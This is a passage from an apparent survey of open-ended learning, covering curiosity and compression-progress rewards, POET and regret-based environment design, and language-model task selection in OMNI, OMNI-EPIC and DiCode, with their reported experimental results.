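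The final archives were much less complete. The arm archive covered 59.9% of the true grid and the maze archive only 27.2%, compared with 79.5% and 52.6% using hand-written descriptors. The searches found many different positions but did not keep them all, because the learned space sometimes failed to distinguish between them.

A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. The search needed 10,000 answers, which Ding and colleagues got from DreamSim, a model trained on 20,000 sets of three images that people had labelled. Another model, CLIP, scored how well each image matched the text. Because DreamSim also measured the variety of the results, a test with people was a fairer check. For each of 100 simple prompts, 50 people compared a grid of these images with a grid of ordinary Stable Diffusion images chosen only for their CLIP scores. They found the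 new grid more diverse in 66.7% of judgments and the ordinary one in 24.8%. They preferred the new grid in 58.4% and the ordinary one in 31.9%.

Labelling time depends heavily on the task. At ten seconds an answer, one person would need about half an hour for the maze's 200 answers, nearly three hours for the arm's 1,000, and about 28 hours for the images' 10,000. A model such as DreamSim removes most of that work, but only if someone has already collected suitable human labels.

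Wang, Xue and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time in *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2025). They ask for both the most similar and the most different pair among three items, which ranks all three pairs. They tested it on four simulated walking robots with 25,000 such questions, again answered by a program, this time comparing how long each foot touched the ground. The learned descriptor ranked all three pairs correctly in 31% to 72% of cases, depending on the robot, compared with about 17% for guessing. It was more accurate than a version that used Ding and colleagues' formula, though only barely on one robot. Searches with the true descriptor still scored about two and a half times as high as searches with the learned one on a combined measure of quality and variety. Wang and colleagues name the number of questions as a limitation.

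### Slow choices, few choosers and hidden differences

Direct choice is slow. Picbreeder gathered about 155,000 selections in three years, while a single automated run for the Skull scored 4.5 million candidates.

The choices also depend on who takes part. Anyone could join Picbreeder, but most visitors only browsed, and the images that survived on the site largely reflected the taste of a few enthusiasts. The ten users who published the most, about 2% of those registered, produced more than half of the top-rated images. One user published over 2,500 images, and the researchers contributed 827.

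Unlike branching, learning from feedback has a problem when people disagree. One person may group pictures by colour and another by subject, but the methods of Ding and Wang fit all the answers into a single space. Wang and colleagues leave such disagreements to future work. Similarity judgments also don't show which differences people think are worth having. In the image experiment, people's labels shaped what counted as different, but the researchers defined a good image as one with a high CLIP score.

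People can judge only what they can see and understand. A picture takes a moment to assess, but comparing two long computer programs might take hours, and a hurried judge would probably compare their surface features. Even with pictures, some important differences aren't visible. The two Skull networks draw the same image, so a visitor would have to breed from both to tell which was the better starting point.

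## Learning progress and compression: the learner's own improvement decides

A learning program does not need the human choices that Picbreeder relied on if it judges tasks by how much it improves when it practises them. It is hard to find a formula that separates what the program can still learn from what it already knows and from what nobody could learn.

### From rarity to compression

The simplest formula rewards rarity. The agent counts how many times it has encountered something, $n(x)$, and receives a reward that falls as the count rises, such as $1/\sqrt{n(x)}$. This works in a small world where the agent can visit everything several times. After that, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) points out, the agent settles into visiting everything equally often and stops learning. In a large world, hardly anything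 occurs twice, so the count depends on which things the agent treats as the same, and somebody has to decide that, just as somebody has to choose the descriptor in novelty search.

A reward for prediction error requires a model that assigns a probability $p(x)$ to each possible observation. The reward is the surprise, $-\log_2 p(x)$, in bits. An event with a probability of one half earns 1 bit, and an event with a probability of one in sixteen earns 4. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls using rewards based on prediction error in 1990, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors would go on to improve. The noisy television breaks that assumption. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, proved that for an ideal predictor the average surprise has two parts:

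$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(s)] = I(s;\theta) + H(s\mid\theta).$$

Here $s$ is the next observation and $\theta$ is the unknown facts about how the environment works. The term $I(s;\theta)$ is how much the observation reveals about those facts, which shrinks as the agent learns. Learning does not reduce the term $H(s\mid\theta)$, which is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew the environment perfectly.

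Learning progress rewards the improvement in a prediction:

$$\log_2 p_{\text{new}}(x) - \log_2 p_{\text{old}}(x),$$

where the new model has trained on $x$ and the old one has not. Schmidhuber adopted this idea in 1991. Under it, a dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring. The agent can already predict the darkness, and it will never get better at predicting the noise.

A model with enough memory can still defeat this formula. It can learn random frames by heart, which lowers its error on them although it has found no pattern. Compression progress closes this gap by counting the size of the model as well. Let $h$ be the agent's whole record of what it has seen and done, and let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits needed to store that record using a compressor $p$, including the bits that describe $p$ itself. The reward is

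$$C(p_{\text{old}},h) - C(p_{\text{new}},h).$$

The program must test both compressors on the same record, because otherwise data that is easy to compress would look like progress. Schmidhuber gives Newton's law of gravity as an example of a large gain, because a very short formula shortens the encoding of many observations of falling objects. He calls something beautiful to an observer if the observer can encode it briefly, and interesting while the encoding is still getting shorter. A listener who has heard a song ten times in a row gains nothing from an eleventh hearing. Music in an unfamiliar style may also offer nothing if the listener cannot yet find any regularity in it.

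Compression progress is difficult to use as a reward. No program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so a real system has to use an imperfect compressor. To measure progress, it must run the old and new versions of the compressor over the whole record and compare the results. The reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, which makes it hard for the agent to work out what it did right.

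### The same three screens under two criteria

Suppose an agent can watch three screens, each showing one of 16 symbols at a time. The first repeats a sequence the agent already knows, the second follows a rule the agent can learn, and the third picks its symbols at random. The table shows the average error in bits per symbol if the agent practises on all three, and how far the error falls in each round.

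| Rounds of practice | Error, known | Error, learnable | Error, random | Progress, known | Progress, learnable | Progress, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the largest error watches the random screen in every round. An agent that seeks rarity probably does the same, because long strings of random symbols almost never repeat. An agent that seeks progress watches the learnable screen, and by round 5 it has little left to learn from it.

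Compression progress would also count the size of the model. Suppose the agent has stored 1,000 symbols from the learnable screen. Between rounds 1 and 2, its error falls by 1.2 bits per symbol, which saves 1,200 bits. If the better model takes 300 more bits to describe, the progress is 900 bits. A model that memorised 1,000 random symbols would save 4,000 bits of error but need about 4,000 extra bits to hold them, so it would make no progress.

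### Measuring progress with two moving averages

When an agent either solves a task or fails it, a program can track the success rate instead of bits. A common method keeps two running averages for each task. After every batch of attempts, with success rate $s$, both averages move part of the way towards $s$:

$$f \leftarrow f + \alpha\,(s-f), \qquad g \leftarrow g + \beta\,(s-g), \qquad \alpha > \beta.$$

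The fast average $f$ reflects recent results and the slow average $g$ reflects older ones. The gap $|f-g|$ serves as the measure of progress.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and the agent has long succeeded at a task 20% of the time, so both averages are 0.20. If its success rate then rises to 40%, 60% and 80% in three batches, the fast average rises to about 0.63 and the slow one only to 0.31. Because the gap is now 0.31, the program has the agent practise this task more. If the agent stays at 80%, the slow average catches up, and after 20 more batches the gap has shrunk to 0.06. The formula uses the absolute value of the gap, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.

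This measure gives a low score to the coin flip that the $p(1-p)$ score of Foster and colleagues rated too highly, because the success rate stays level and the two averages end up close together. They won't match exactly, because luck moves the fast average more than the slow one, and with only a few attempts per batch, a lucky streak can look like learning.

Progress in a model's predictions takes more computation to measure, because the program has to train the model and then test it again. Elmoznino and colleagues tried to avoid this with sequence models that adapt to their input without further training. Their reward compares how well such a model predicts the rest of a sequence with and without a given observation. They proved that no reward built from a finite number of such predictions can match the true information gain in every environment. But their reward approaches the true gain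 over long sequences if the result of each action does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments.

### POET's difficulty window

A program can also promote progress indirectly, by discarding tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did this with a simulated two-legged walker and obstacle courses that the program generated. The walker scored points for moving forward and lost 100 points if it fell.

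POET keeps a set of courses, each paired with its own walker, and starts from flat ground. At intervals it picks courses whose walkers score at least 200 and makes 512 altered copies, which may have wider gaps, higher stumps or rougher ground. It tests each copy with the walker from the original course and keeps the copy only if the walker scores between 50 and 300. A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. The program ranks the remaining courses with the formula from novelty search, comparing each with the five most similar courses so far, and admits the most novel. This is the procedure in the paper's pseudocode, but according to its account of the experiments, courses with lower scores took priority when there were too many.

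Each walker trains on its own course, but POET regularly tests it on the others and lets it replace the current walker on any course where it does better. In one run, the walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET added small stumps to a copy of that course, where the same walker eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then moved the standing walker back to the flat course, where it reached a score of 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of computation.

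Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on courses that POET had generated and solved. On three of these courses, the best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle, because standing still lowers the score less than falling. A gradual curriculum that led straight towards each target, with the same computing budget, often succeeded on the easiest group of courses but fell well short on the harder ones. When the researchers switched off the exchange of walkers, POET never solved a course in the hardest group.

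As with Picbreeder's Skull, the researchers chose the targets from the system's own successes. They acknowledge in the paper that POET is not guaranteed to reach a course that someone else picked.

The original POET measured novelty from a short list of terrain features that its designers had chosen, such as gap width and roughness. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the list with a ranking of agents. The program runs every current and archived walker on a new course. It treats all scores below a floor as equal, and all scores above a ceiling as equal, because total failure and easy success give no information about learning. It then ranks the walkers, and the course counts as new if their order is unusual. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first on a course full of stumps. This measure needs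 no description of the terrain, so it could work in other settings. It still depends on the designers' scoring rule, which penalizes wasted energy.

### Regret and the problem of lucky levels

A difficulty window looks only at how well the agent does now. Regret compares that with how well any agent could do. For an agent $\pi$ on a level $\theta$, where $U_\theta$ is the expected score and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best possible agent for that level,

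$$\text{regret}(\pi,\theta) = U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

Regret is the gap between the best possible agent's score on a level and the learning agent's score. It is zero on levels the agent has mastered and on impossible levels, where even the best possible agent fails. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, a 2020 paper, pairs a generator that searches for high-regret levels with an agent that trains to reduce its regret. If the two reach an equilibrium, the agent's highest regret on any level is as low as possible.

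Nobody knows the best possible score on a newly generated level, so the 2020 paper used a second agent as a stand-in. A popular later method takes the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the score predicted by the agent's own value estimate. Randomness can make this result misleading. Suppose a level gives 1 point on a tenth of all attempts, whatever the agent does. Its true regret is zero, since the best possible agent also averages 0.1. But after one lucky attempt, the method subtracts 0.1 from 1 and estimates the regret as 0.9. Practice will never reduce that estimate, so the generator has the same problem as a curious agent drawn to a noisy television. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) warns that such errors can lead the generator to overemphasise tasks where the agent does badly because of randomness.

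Estimates can fail even without a lottery. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested a simulated robot on 2,500 navigation levels, spread evenly from those it always failed to those it always solved. The estimate based on the highest past score did not correlate with learnability, $p(1-p)$, and rose slightly with the success rate $p$. Agents trained with this estimate therefore spent much of their time on levels they had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot, which saw only part of its surroundings, was poor at predicting its own score. Regret worked well in settings simple enough to compute it exactly.

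As an alternative, Rutherford and colleagues regularly tested the agent on about 5,000 random levels, kept the 1,000 with the highest learnability, $p(1-p)$, and trained on a mixture of these and new random levels. This did better than the regret-based methods in all four test domains. This score would not rule out the lottery level entirely, since a 10% success rate gives a learnability of 0.09, but that is well below the maximum of 0.25. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same score to choose its levels.

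Other researchers have kept regret and tried to estimate it better. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a game with keys and chests in which the generator did poorly with biased estimates and much better with an estimator built with knowledge of the game. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report a new estimate that identifies hard levels more reliably. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, identified a problem that even perfect estimates would not solve. Some regret, the gap between the agent and the best possible agent, may be impossible to remove through practice. Once the agent has reduced its worst regret as far as it can, the generator keeps serving the levels where that regret remains, and the agent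 stops improving on others where it could still learn.

### Predicting progress before paying for it

Learning progress and compression progress measure what a program has gained from past effort. An open-ended system has to choose what to train on next, and it cannot try everything first. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore argue that interestingness should be a prediction of future compression progress. They note that people often call something interesting because they feel there is more to discover in it.

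A program could try to learn such predictions from experience, but they give three reasons why this is hard. The right answer keeps changing, because a task that taught the learner something yesterday may teach it nothing today. Each example takes a lot of computation to produce, since measuring how much a task teaches may require a full training run. And when a model improves after training on a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items caused the improvement.

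Herrmann and Schmidhuber turn instead to the history of progress on a single object, and ask whether it predicts what comes next. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces the data $x$ within $r$ steps of computation. Plotting this length against $r$ gives a complexity-runtime profile. For example, the fastest way to produce the first million digits of $\pi$ is to store and print them all, which takes about 3.3 million bits. The curve drops steeply once $r$ is large enough for a short program to calculate the digits from a formula. Truly random digits would give a flat line, because more computing wouldn't reveal a shorter description. To judge whether an item is interesting to a particular learner, they attach it to the learner's compressed knowledge and look at the profile of the two together. A drop may then mean that the new item has made sense of something the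 learner had already stored.

Suppose the learner has followed the curve up to some point and the last drop was a while ago. Herrmann and Schmidhuber proved that the chance of another drop is roughly

$$2^{-(t-m)},$$

where $m$ marks the last drop, $t$ marks the present, and a correction depends on the length of the data. The expected amount of further compression falls at the same rate. Every additional unit without a breakthrough roughly halves it. How large the earlier breakthroughs were, or how many there were, makes almost no difference. This conflicts with common practice, including the gap between two moving averages, which grows with the size of the recent gain.

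The formula measures $t$ and $m$ in bits of program complexity, so it doesn't give a rate per hour of training. Converting these bits into running time requires the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of a given length can run before it halts. That function grows faster than any function a computer could calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

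The result also depends on what kind of data the world contains. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compared three assumptions, using the example of a monkey at a keyboard. If the monkey types the data directly, long regularities are rare and the learner should expect little progress. If the monkey types a program that then produces the data, hidden structure is more common, and expected progress is higher by a factor that grows with the square of the room left for shortening. The third assumption also penalises programs that take a long time to run. Expected progress is then close to zero, because any worthwhile shortcut would probably have been found already.

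To test whether any of this holds at realistic running times, they ran every program up to a certain length in three very different systems, for at most 100,000 steps each. They ran about 120 million 2-tag systems, which are sets of rules for rewriting strings of letters; about 34 million starting patterns for Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells; and about 2.3 billion programs in Brainfuck, a minimal programming language. All three are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given unlimited memory. When several programs produced the same output at different speeds, the researchers could draw that output's actual profile. In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last progress, the less progress was still to come on average. The penalty for slow programs made less difference than the theory predicts, especially in Rule 110.

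These tests support the rule that recent progress is a good sign, but they cover the outputs of very short programs, not the training of neural networks. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect richer subjects to behave differently. Biology and the weather seem to have new regularities at every level of detail, and a long history of discoveries may be a better guide there than the date of the latest one. Herrmann and Schmidhuber still prefer a learner that assesses its own prospects to a language model that guesses what people would want to learn.

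### A curiosity bonus for a language model

The older criterion, prediction error, is still used. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds it to a system in which a language model works on one open problem at a time. The model writes programs that propose solutions, an evaluator scores them, and training reinforces the better attempts. Training on scores alone can make the model abandon a weak approach that might have become a strong one.

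CURIO adds a small network that predicts how the language model's internal state will change after each token (word fragment) the model writes. When the model chooses a token other than its most likely one, the training signal includes a bonus that depends on how the prediction error compares with the average. The bonus can be negative if the change was easy to predict, and its weight declines during training. The small network receives the chosen token as an input, so a random choice does not in itself cause error. The network may still be wrong simply because it is too small or because the language model keeps changing.

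Feng and colleagues tested models with 8 billion to 235 billion parameters on six mathematical problems and on removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. CURIO did better than the same training without a bonus on five of the mathematical problems and equally well on the sixth, packing circles into a square. The largest gain came on a problem about Hadamard matrices, where the biggest model's average score over three runs rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Most other gains were much smaller. On some problems, the highest bonus setting did worse than no bonus.

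The programs also became more varied, but the measure of variety compared their length, number of lines and characters, which may not reflect different ideas. The paper cautions that a large prediction error does not prove that a step is new or will lead to an improvement. CURIO can tolerate this because curiosity affects only where the model searches, while the evaluator still decides which solutions are good.

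### Whose benefit the formulas measure

Schmidhuber deliberately separates curiosity from outside goals. In his framework, an agent can receive an external reward, which people might use to set it a task, and an internal reward for compression progress. A designer can add the two together. In the paper, he concentrates on the case where the external reward is zero. He assumes that explaining the past better will help with later tasks, and explicitly leaves aside the possibility that curiosity could "kill the cat".

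An agent watching the learnable screen in the table would earn the same reward whether the symbols recorded the spread of a disease or the door codes of a block of flats, because its error would fall from 3.6 bits to 0.3 in both cases. Human preferences enter POET and regret-based design through the score, since somebody decided that walking forward was good and falling was bad. But the rule for choosing the next course does not depend on whether anyone needs a robot that can cross a field of stumps. Hughes and colleagues want open-ended systems to move towards knowledge that people can understand and benefit from, but none of these formulas includes a term for human understanding or benefit.

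## OMNI and OMNI-EPIC: a language model picks the next task

An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress will practise anything it is getting better at, whether or not anyone cares about the result. OMNI keeps that measure but lets a language model almost entirely override it. Zhang and colleagues call this a model of interestingness, a foundation model prompted to identify tasks people would find worthwhile and new. They argue that written definitions of "interesting" fail because programs can satisfy them without doing anything interesting. A model trained on human writing may be able to judge what is interesting without such a definition.

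### How OMNI chooses a task

At regular intervals, the program tests the agent on every task and gives each one a weight based on learning progress. It then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones, starting with the task that has the highest success rate, which automatically counts as interesting. The program prompts the language model with the information that the agent can already do this task well, and the model labels all the others. The program sets aside those labelled boring, adds the most successful of the rest to the interesting group, and prompts the model again. It repeats this until every task is sorted.

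If $w(t)$ is the learning-progress weight of task $t$, the probability that the agent practises it next is

$$P(t)=\frac{w(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_{u} w(u)\,m(u)},$$

where $m(t)$ is 1 for an interesting task and 0.001 for a boring one.

Suppose an agent in a mining game is improving equally fast at ten tasks: placing a table, and collecting 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10 pieces of wood. If tasks were chosen by learning progress alone, the agent would spend a tenth of its practice on the table. If the language model labels the nine wood tasks boring, the table gets 99% of the practice. Learning progress still determines how practice is divided among the interesting tasks, but a task labelled boring is almost never chosen, however much the agent could learn from it.

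Zhang and colleagues put their own wishes into the prompt. In their first experiments they told GPT-3, "You want to learn as many different skills as possible." That prompt doesn't mention human interests, so the claim that the model's answers reflect them rests on its training data. The prompt also includes three worked examples. In one, the player can already collect wood, and the sample answers mark collecting one, two or three pieces of wood as uninteresting, which shows the model that doing a mastered task in larger quantities is boring. A later prompt, written for GPT-4, explains more fully that the agent should acquire skills that prepare it for whatever "someone might ask it to perform".

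### Fifteen skills among more than a thousand tasks

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. Many tasks depend on earlier ones: a player needs a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, and stone to make a better pickaxe. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of the game and labeled the 15 tasks unrelated to survival as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the 15 in larger quantities, such as making 2 to 5 stone swords, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks, for which the program recorded every attempt as a failure.

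Agents trained on tasks picked uniformly at random, by learning progress alone, or by OMNI, with 10 runs of 100 million steps for each method. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives medians over the runs and leaves out the impossible tasks.

| Method | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105) | Average success, interesting tasks | Average success, all 105 |
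|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 | 4 | 10% | 3% |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52% | 42% |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 78% | 56% |

Uniform sampling did badly because about nine in ten of the tasks it chose were impossible. Choosing tasks by learning progress avoided those, but the agent kept practising new quantities of the same thing. OMNI's agents hardly practised the boring tasks, yet they learned more of them than the agents trained on learning progress alone, presumably because an agent that is good at finding wood can collect five pieces almost as easily as one.

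The same ranking appeared in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions. Its 1,364 tasks chain together up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The agents learned 1 task with uniform sampling, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. Most of the tasks were far too hard for any of the agents, and even OMNI's average success rate was 0.75%.

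### An easy distinction, drawn by the researchers

The score on interesting tasks is partly circular. Zhang and colleagues decided which tasks were interesting, created the boring ones by repeating the interesting ones, and then showed the model the same rule in its prompt. They also built what they call an oracle, a version of OMNI that used their own labels in place of the model's. OMNI performed almost exactly as well as the oracle, which they take as evidence that foundation models capture much of what people find interesting. But they did not ask anyone else to rate the tasks.

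Another OMNI experiment suggests that separating interesting tasks from boring ones required little judgement. In place of the language model, a program turned each task description into a vector and grouped similar descriptions. Once one task in a group counted as interesting, the rest counted as boring. This program did as well as OMNI on the repeated tasks.

It did worse when 105 boring tasks were added, each combining two of the original 15, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The descriptions of these tasks are longer and look different, so a program that compares descriptions can overrate their novelty. The language model could take into account that an agent able to do both parts has little left to learn. In shorter runs of 30 million steps, OMNI's agents learned 96 of the 210 interesting and boring tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone. The examples in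 the published Crafter prompt contain no combined tasks, so these tasks are a better test of the model's judgement.

OMNI did make the agents more capable, since the totals over all tasks don't depend on whose labels are right. The experiments support the claim that a language model can recognise redundant tasks and that skipping them saves time. They don't show that it can tell which of two quite different skills people would value more. Later work compared models' judgements with the choices of working researchers.

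### Inventing tasks in a kitchen

In the experiments described above, the model only labelled tasks from a list. In a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 invent the tasks, three at a time, and write the conditions for checking whether the agent had completed each one. GPT-4 received a list of what the agent could and could not yet do. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine.

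After a million training steps, OMNI's agents could do 13 tasks at least 60% of the time. Agents trained on randomly generated tasks learned 2 if learning progress guided their practice and none if it did not. The random tasks could require up to ten successive conditions. One combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread. GPT-4's suggestions were much simpler, and it was instructed to suggest tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. No version of the experiment asked only for learnable tasks, so OMNI's advantage may have come mostly from choosing easier tasks rather than more interesting ones. Each group of agents was also tested only on tasks from its own training, so the three totals refer to different tasks.

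### OMNI-EPIC writes the world as well as the task

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the method by having a language model write the whole training environment as a computer program. EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code". A program can in principle describe any world that a computer can simulate, whereas a kitchen simulator limits an agent to kitchens. In practice, Faldor and colleagues used one physics simulator and, in their main experiments, a small wheeled robot that could drive, turn and jump.

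OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of tasks that robots have learned and tasks they have failed to learn. To create a new task, it picks one from the archive at random and finds the tasks most similar to it, up to five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, uses these to describe the new task, then writes code for the environment, the reward, the conditions for ending an attempt and a test of success. If the code doesn't run, the system gives the model the error message and has it try again, up to five times.

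Next, a different model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive, because the first model was shown only a small part of the archive and may have repeated an existing task. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to check that it is new. If GPT-4o judges the task uninteresting, the system discards it. Otherwise a robot trains on the task, starting with the skills of a robot that solved a similar one. If the robot fails, the system can revise the task once before recording it as a failure.

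Under Faldor and colleagues' instructions for this second check, a task qualifies if it meets any one of five conditions: it is novel, it is creative or surprising, it is "Fun or engaging to watch", it is suitably challenging, or it is "Useful according to humans". An entertaining task could pass even if it was no use to anyone. The instructions for inventing tasks also rule out mazes and lengthy tasks, and require designs that are harmless and consistent with human values. Faldor and colleagues chose all of these rules before the run began.

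In one long run, the system produced 200 tasks, including robot football, a search for a missing person in a two-storey building, and clearing a construction site while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. Faldor and colleagues point out that many tasks had moving parts, although none of the three starting tasks did. But the worked examples they supplied with the prompts included a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button, so the model's input already contained a moving part.

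OMNI-EPIC skipped training in this run and assumed that the robots could solve every task, so the run demonstrates variety but not learning. In the construction site task, the robot is supposed to pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks and put them into the right bins. The robot can't grip anything, and the generated code counts an item as picked up as soon as the robot touches it.

### What each part of OMNI-EPIC contributes

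Five shorter runs included training. In the run the paper describes in most detail, robots learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the second check rejected only one task. Robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, so the system combined the two, and a robot learned that task as well. After a robot failed on a course with many obstacles, the system produced a similar one with fewer.

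Faldor and colleagues then tested two reduced versions of the system to see what the missing parts did. One had no request for interesting tasks in its prompt and no second check. The other had no archive. They measured variety by turning each task into a vector, reducing the vectors to two dimensions and counting how many cells of a grid the tasks filled. In long runs without training, the full system filled significantly more cells than either reduced version. In the shorter runs with training, the differences were not always significant.

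OMNI-EPIC also counted the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard when created, that a robot eventually solved, and that a foundation model judged interesting. The full system scored highest, but this measure favours it because a foundation model had already rejected its uninteresting tasks. The full system also scored highest on an older version of the count that ignores interestingness, which makes the result more convincing.

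Other changes affected how much the robots learned:

- When the model saw random examples from the archive instead of similar ones, robots learned 5 tasks, compared with 16 in the run described above.
- When it saw no failed tasks, they learned 7. The model kept proposing tasks like those that robots had already failed.
- When the prompt asked for interesting tasks but not for learnable ones, they learned none.
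- When robots started each task from scratch, they learned 37% of the tasks, compared with 63% when they built on earlier training.

The complete failure without learnability suggests that interestingness is a poor guide by itself. But the prompt in that test also included a request for "a large number of diverse objects and terrains", which the normal prompt did not, and this may have caused some of the added difficulty. The first three results also seem to come from single runs.

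In the paper's one study with people, fifty participants watched videos of robots and judged whether each had completed its task. They agreed with the code that automatically checks for success 72.7% of the time, so the code may be wrong fairly often. Nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting, so neither OMNI nor OMNI-EPIC tests its model of interestingness against the views of people outside the research team.

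### A 2026 successor with a fixed goal

A direct successor, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, still has a language model write training environments but drops human interest as the criterion. It trains an agent to play one existing game, Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with dungeons and combat. The method, DiCode, searches its archive for levels that the agent solves at least half the time but whose later variants, if any, it still mostly fails. Among these it favours the levels with the highest learnability score, $p(1-p)$. The language model receives a description of the chosen level and the agent's recent success rates, then writes a new variant, which can change the starting equipment, the landscape, the rules of combat and the goal.

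For example, one early level placed workbenches and extra resources near the agent so it could practise making iron armour. Once the agent did well, the model wrote a variant without this help. The researchers had to add a large bonus for reaching a level's goal, because otherwise the agent would collect the game's easy rewards for eating and gathering and ignore what the level was supposed to teach.

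After 2 billion steps, agents trained with DiCode scored an average of 48.55 over 8 runs, compared with 41.59 for the best alternative, ordinary training on the game itself. The improvement was greatest on tasks that require long preparation. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of games, compared with 15% for the best alternative. They also defeated gnome warriors in about 15% of games and gnome archers in 11%, while agents trained by the other methods never defeated either.

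The language model's general knowledge of what makes a good lesson was of little use without information about what this particular agent could do. When the model received only a description of the game, with no parent level or success rates, the score fell to 41.12, about the same as ordinary training. When it could choose goals but not change the surroundings or rules, the score was 42.82. With the same prompts, the score rose with model size, from 44.38 at 30 billion parameters to 45.88 at 80 billion and 48.55 at 235 billion.

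DiCode does not need a model of human interest because people have already chosen the game, and the game's score determines what counts as progress. The paper acknowledges that it is still difficult to tell useful stepping stones from distractions. The problem is harder for an open-ended system with no final game, because it has no score to show afterward which ones were useful.

### Whether human interest is the right guide

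Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will carry over to a general, self-improving learner. In their view, OMNI amounts to asking what a person would want to learn next. People and machines have different learning mechanisms and prior knowledge, so material that teaches a person may not teach a machine. A language model also cannot inspect itself to tell what it is about to understand, so it can only judge material from the outside.

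Zhang and colleagues added tasks to Crafter that differed only in wording, such as "gather wood" and "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled the synonyms boring, as most English speakers would. But the agent received each description as a set of unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from experience that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, compared with 302 for agents guided by learning progress alone and 389 for agents guided by the researchers' own labels.

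When Zhang and colleagues added a note to the prompt explaining that the agent did not know which words were synonyms, the model labelled the synonyms interesting and the total rose to 393. The mistake was easy to correct once they understood it, but they could measure the shortfall only because they had their own correct labels, which nobody would have in a larger world. In preliminary tests, GPT-3 and GPT-4 revised their labels when given the agent's success rates, which suggests that a model might sometimes find such mistakes without help.

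More recent systems give the model more information about the learner. *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) shows the model videos of the learner. In one battle from the strategy game StarCraft, a team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers and then lost to a single remaining enemy. The team had never won, so its win rate did not show that it was close to succeeding. Given the video, the model recommended more practice on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. The method produced better training sequences with videos than with text alone.

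None of this answers a more basic reply to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, that human relevance is the purpose of the system and not just a way to predict learning. An agent could learn rapidly forever and produce nothing that anyone wants. Hughes and colleagues give human observers priority for this reason, and Zhang and colleagues hope for breakthroughs comparable to farming and vaccines. OMNI also measures learning by the agent's own success rates, and uses the language model only to judge which of the learnable tasks deserve attention.

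This reply is persuasive about a system's goals but less so about the steps towards them. Someone who wanted cars from Picbreeder would have had no reason to keep the alien face that led to one. A machine may need to learn a task that people find dull before it can learn something they care about, and OMNI would reduce that task's chance of being chosen a thousandfold. Zhang and colleagues' experiments measured how many tasks the agents learned, not whether anyone valued the results. They are evidence that the model's labels speed up learning, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber question using human interest for that purpose.

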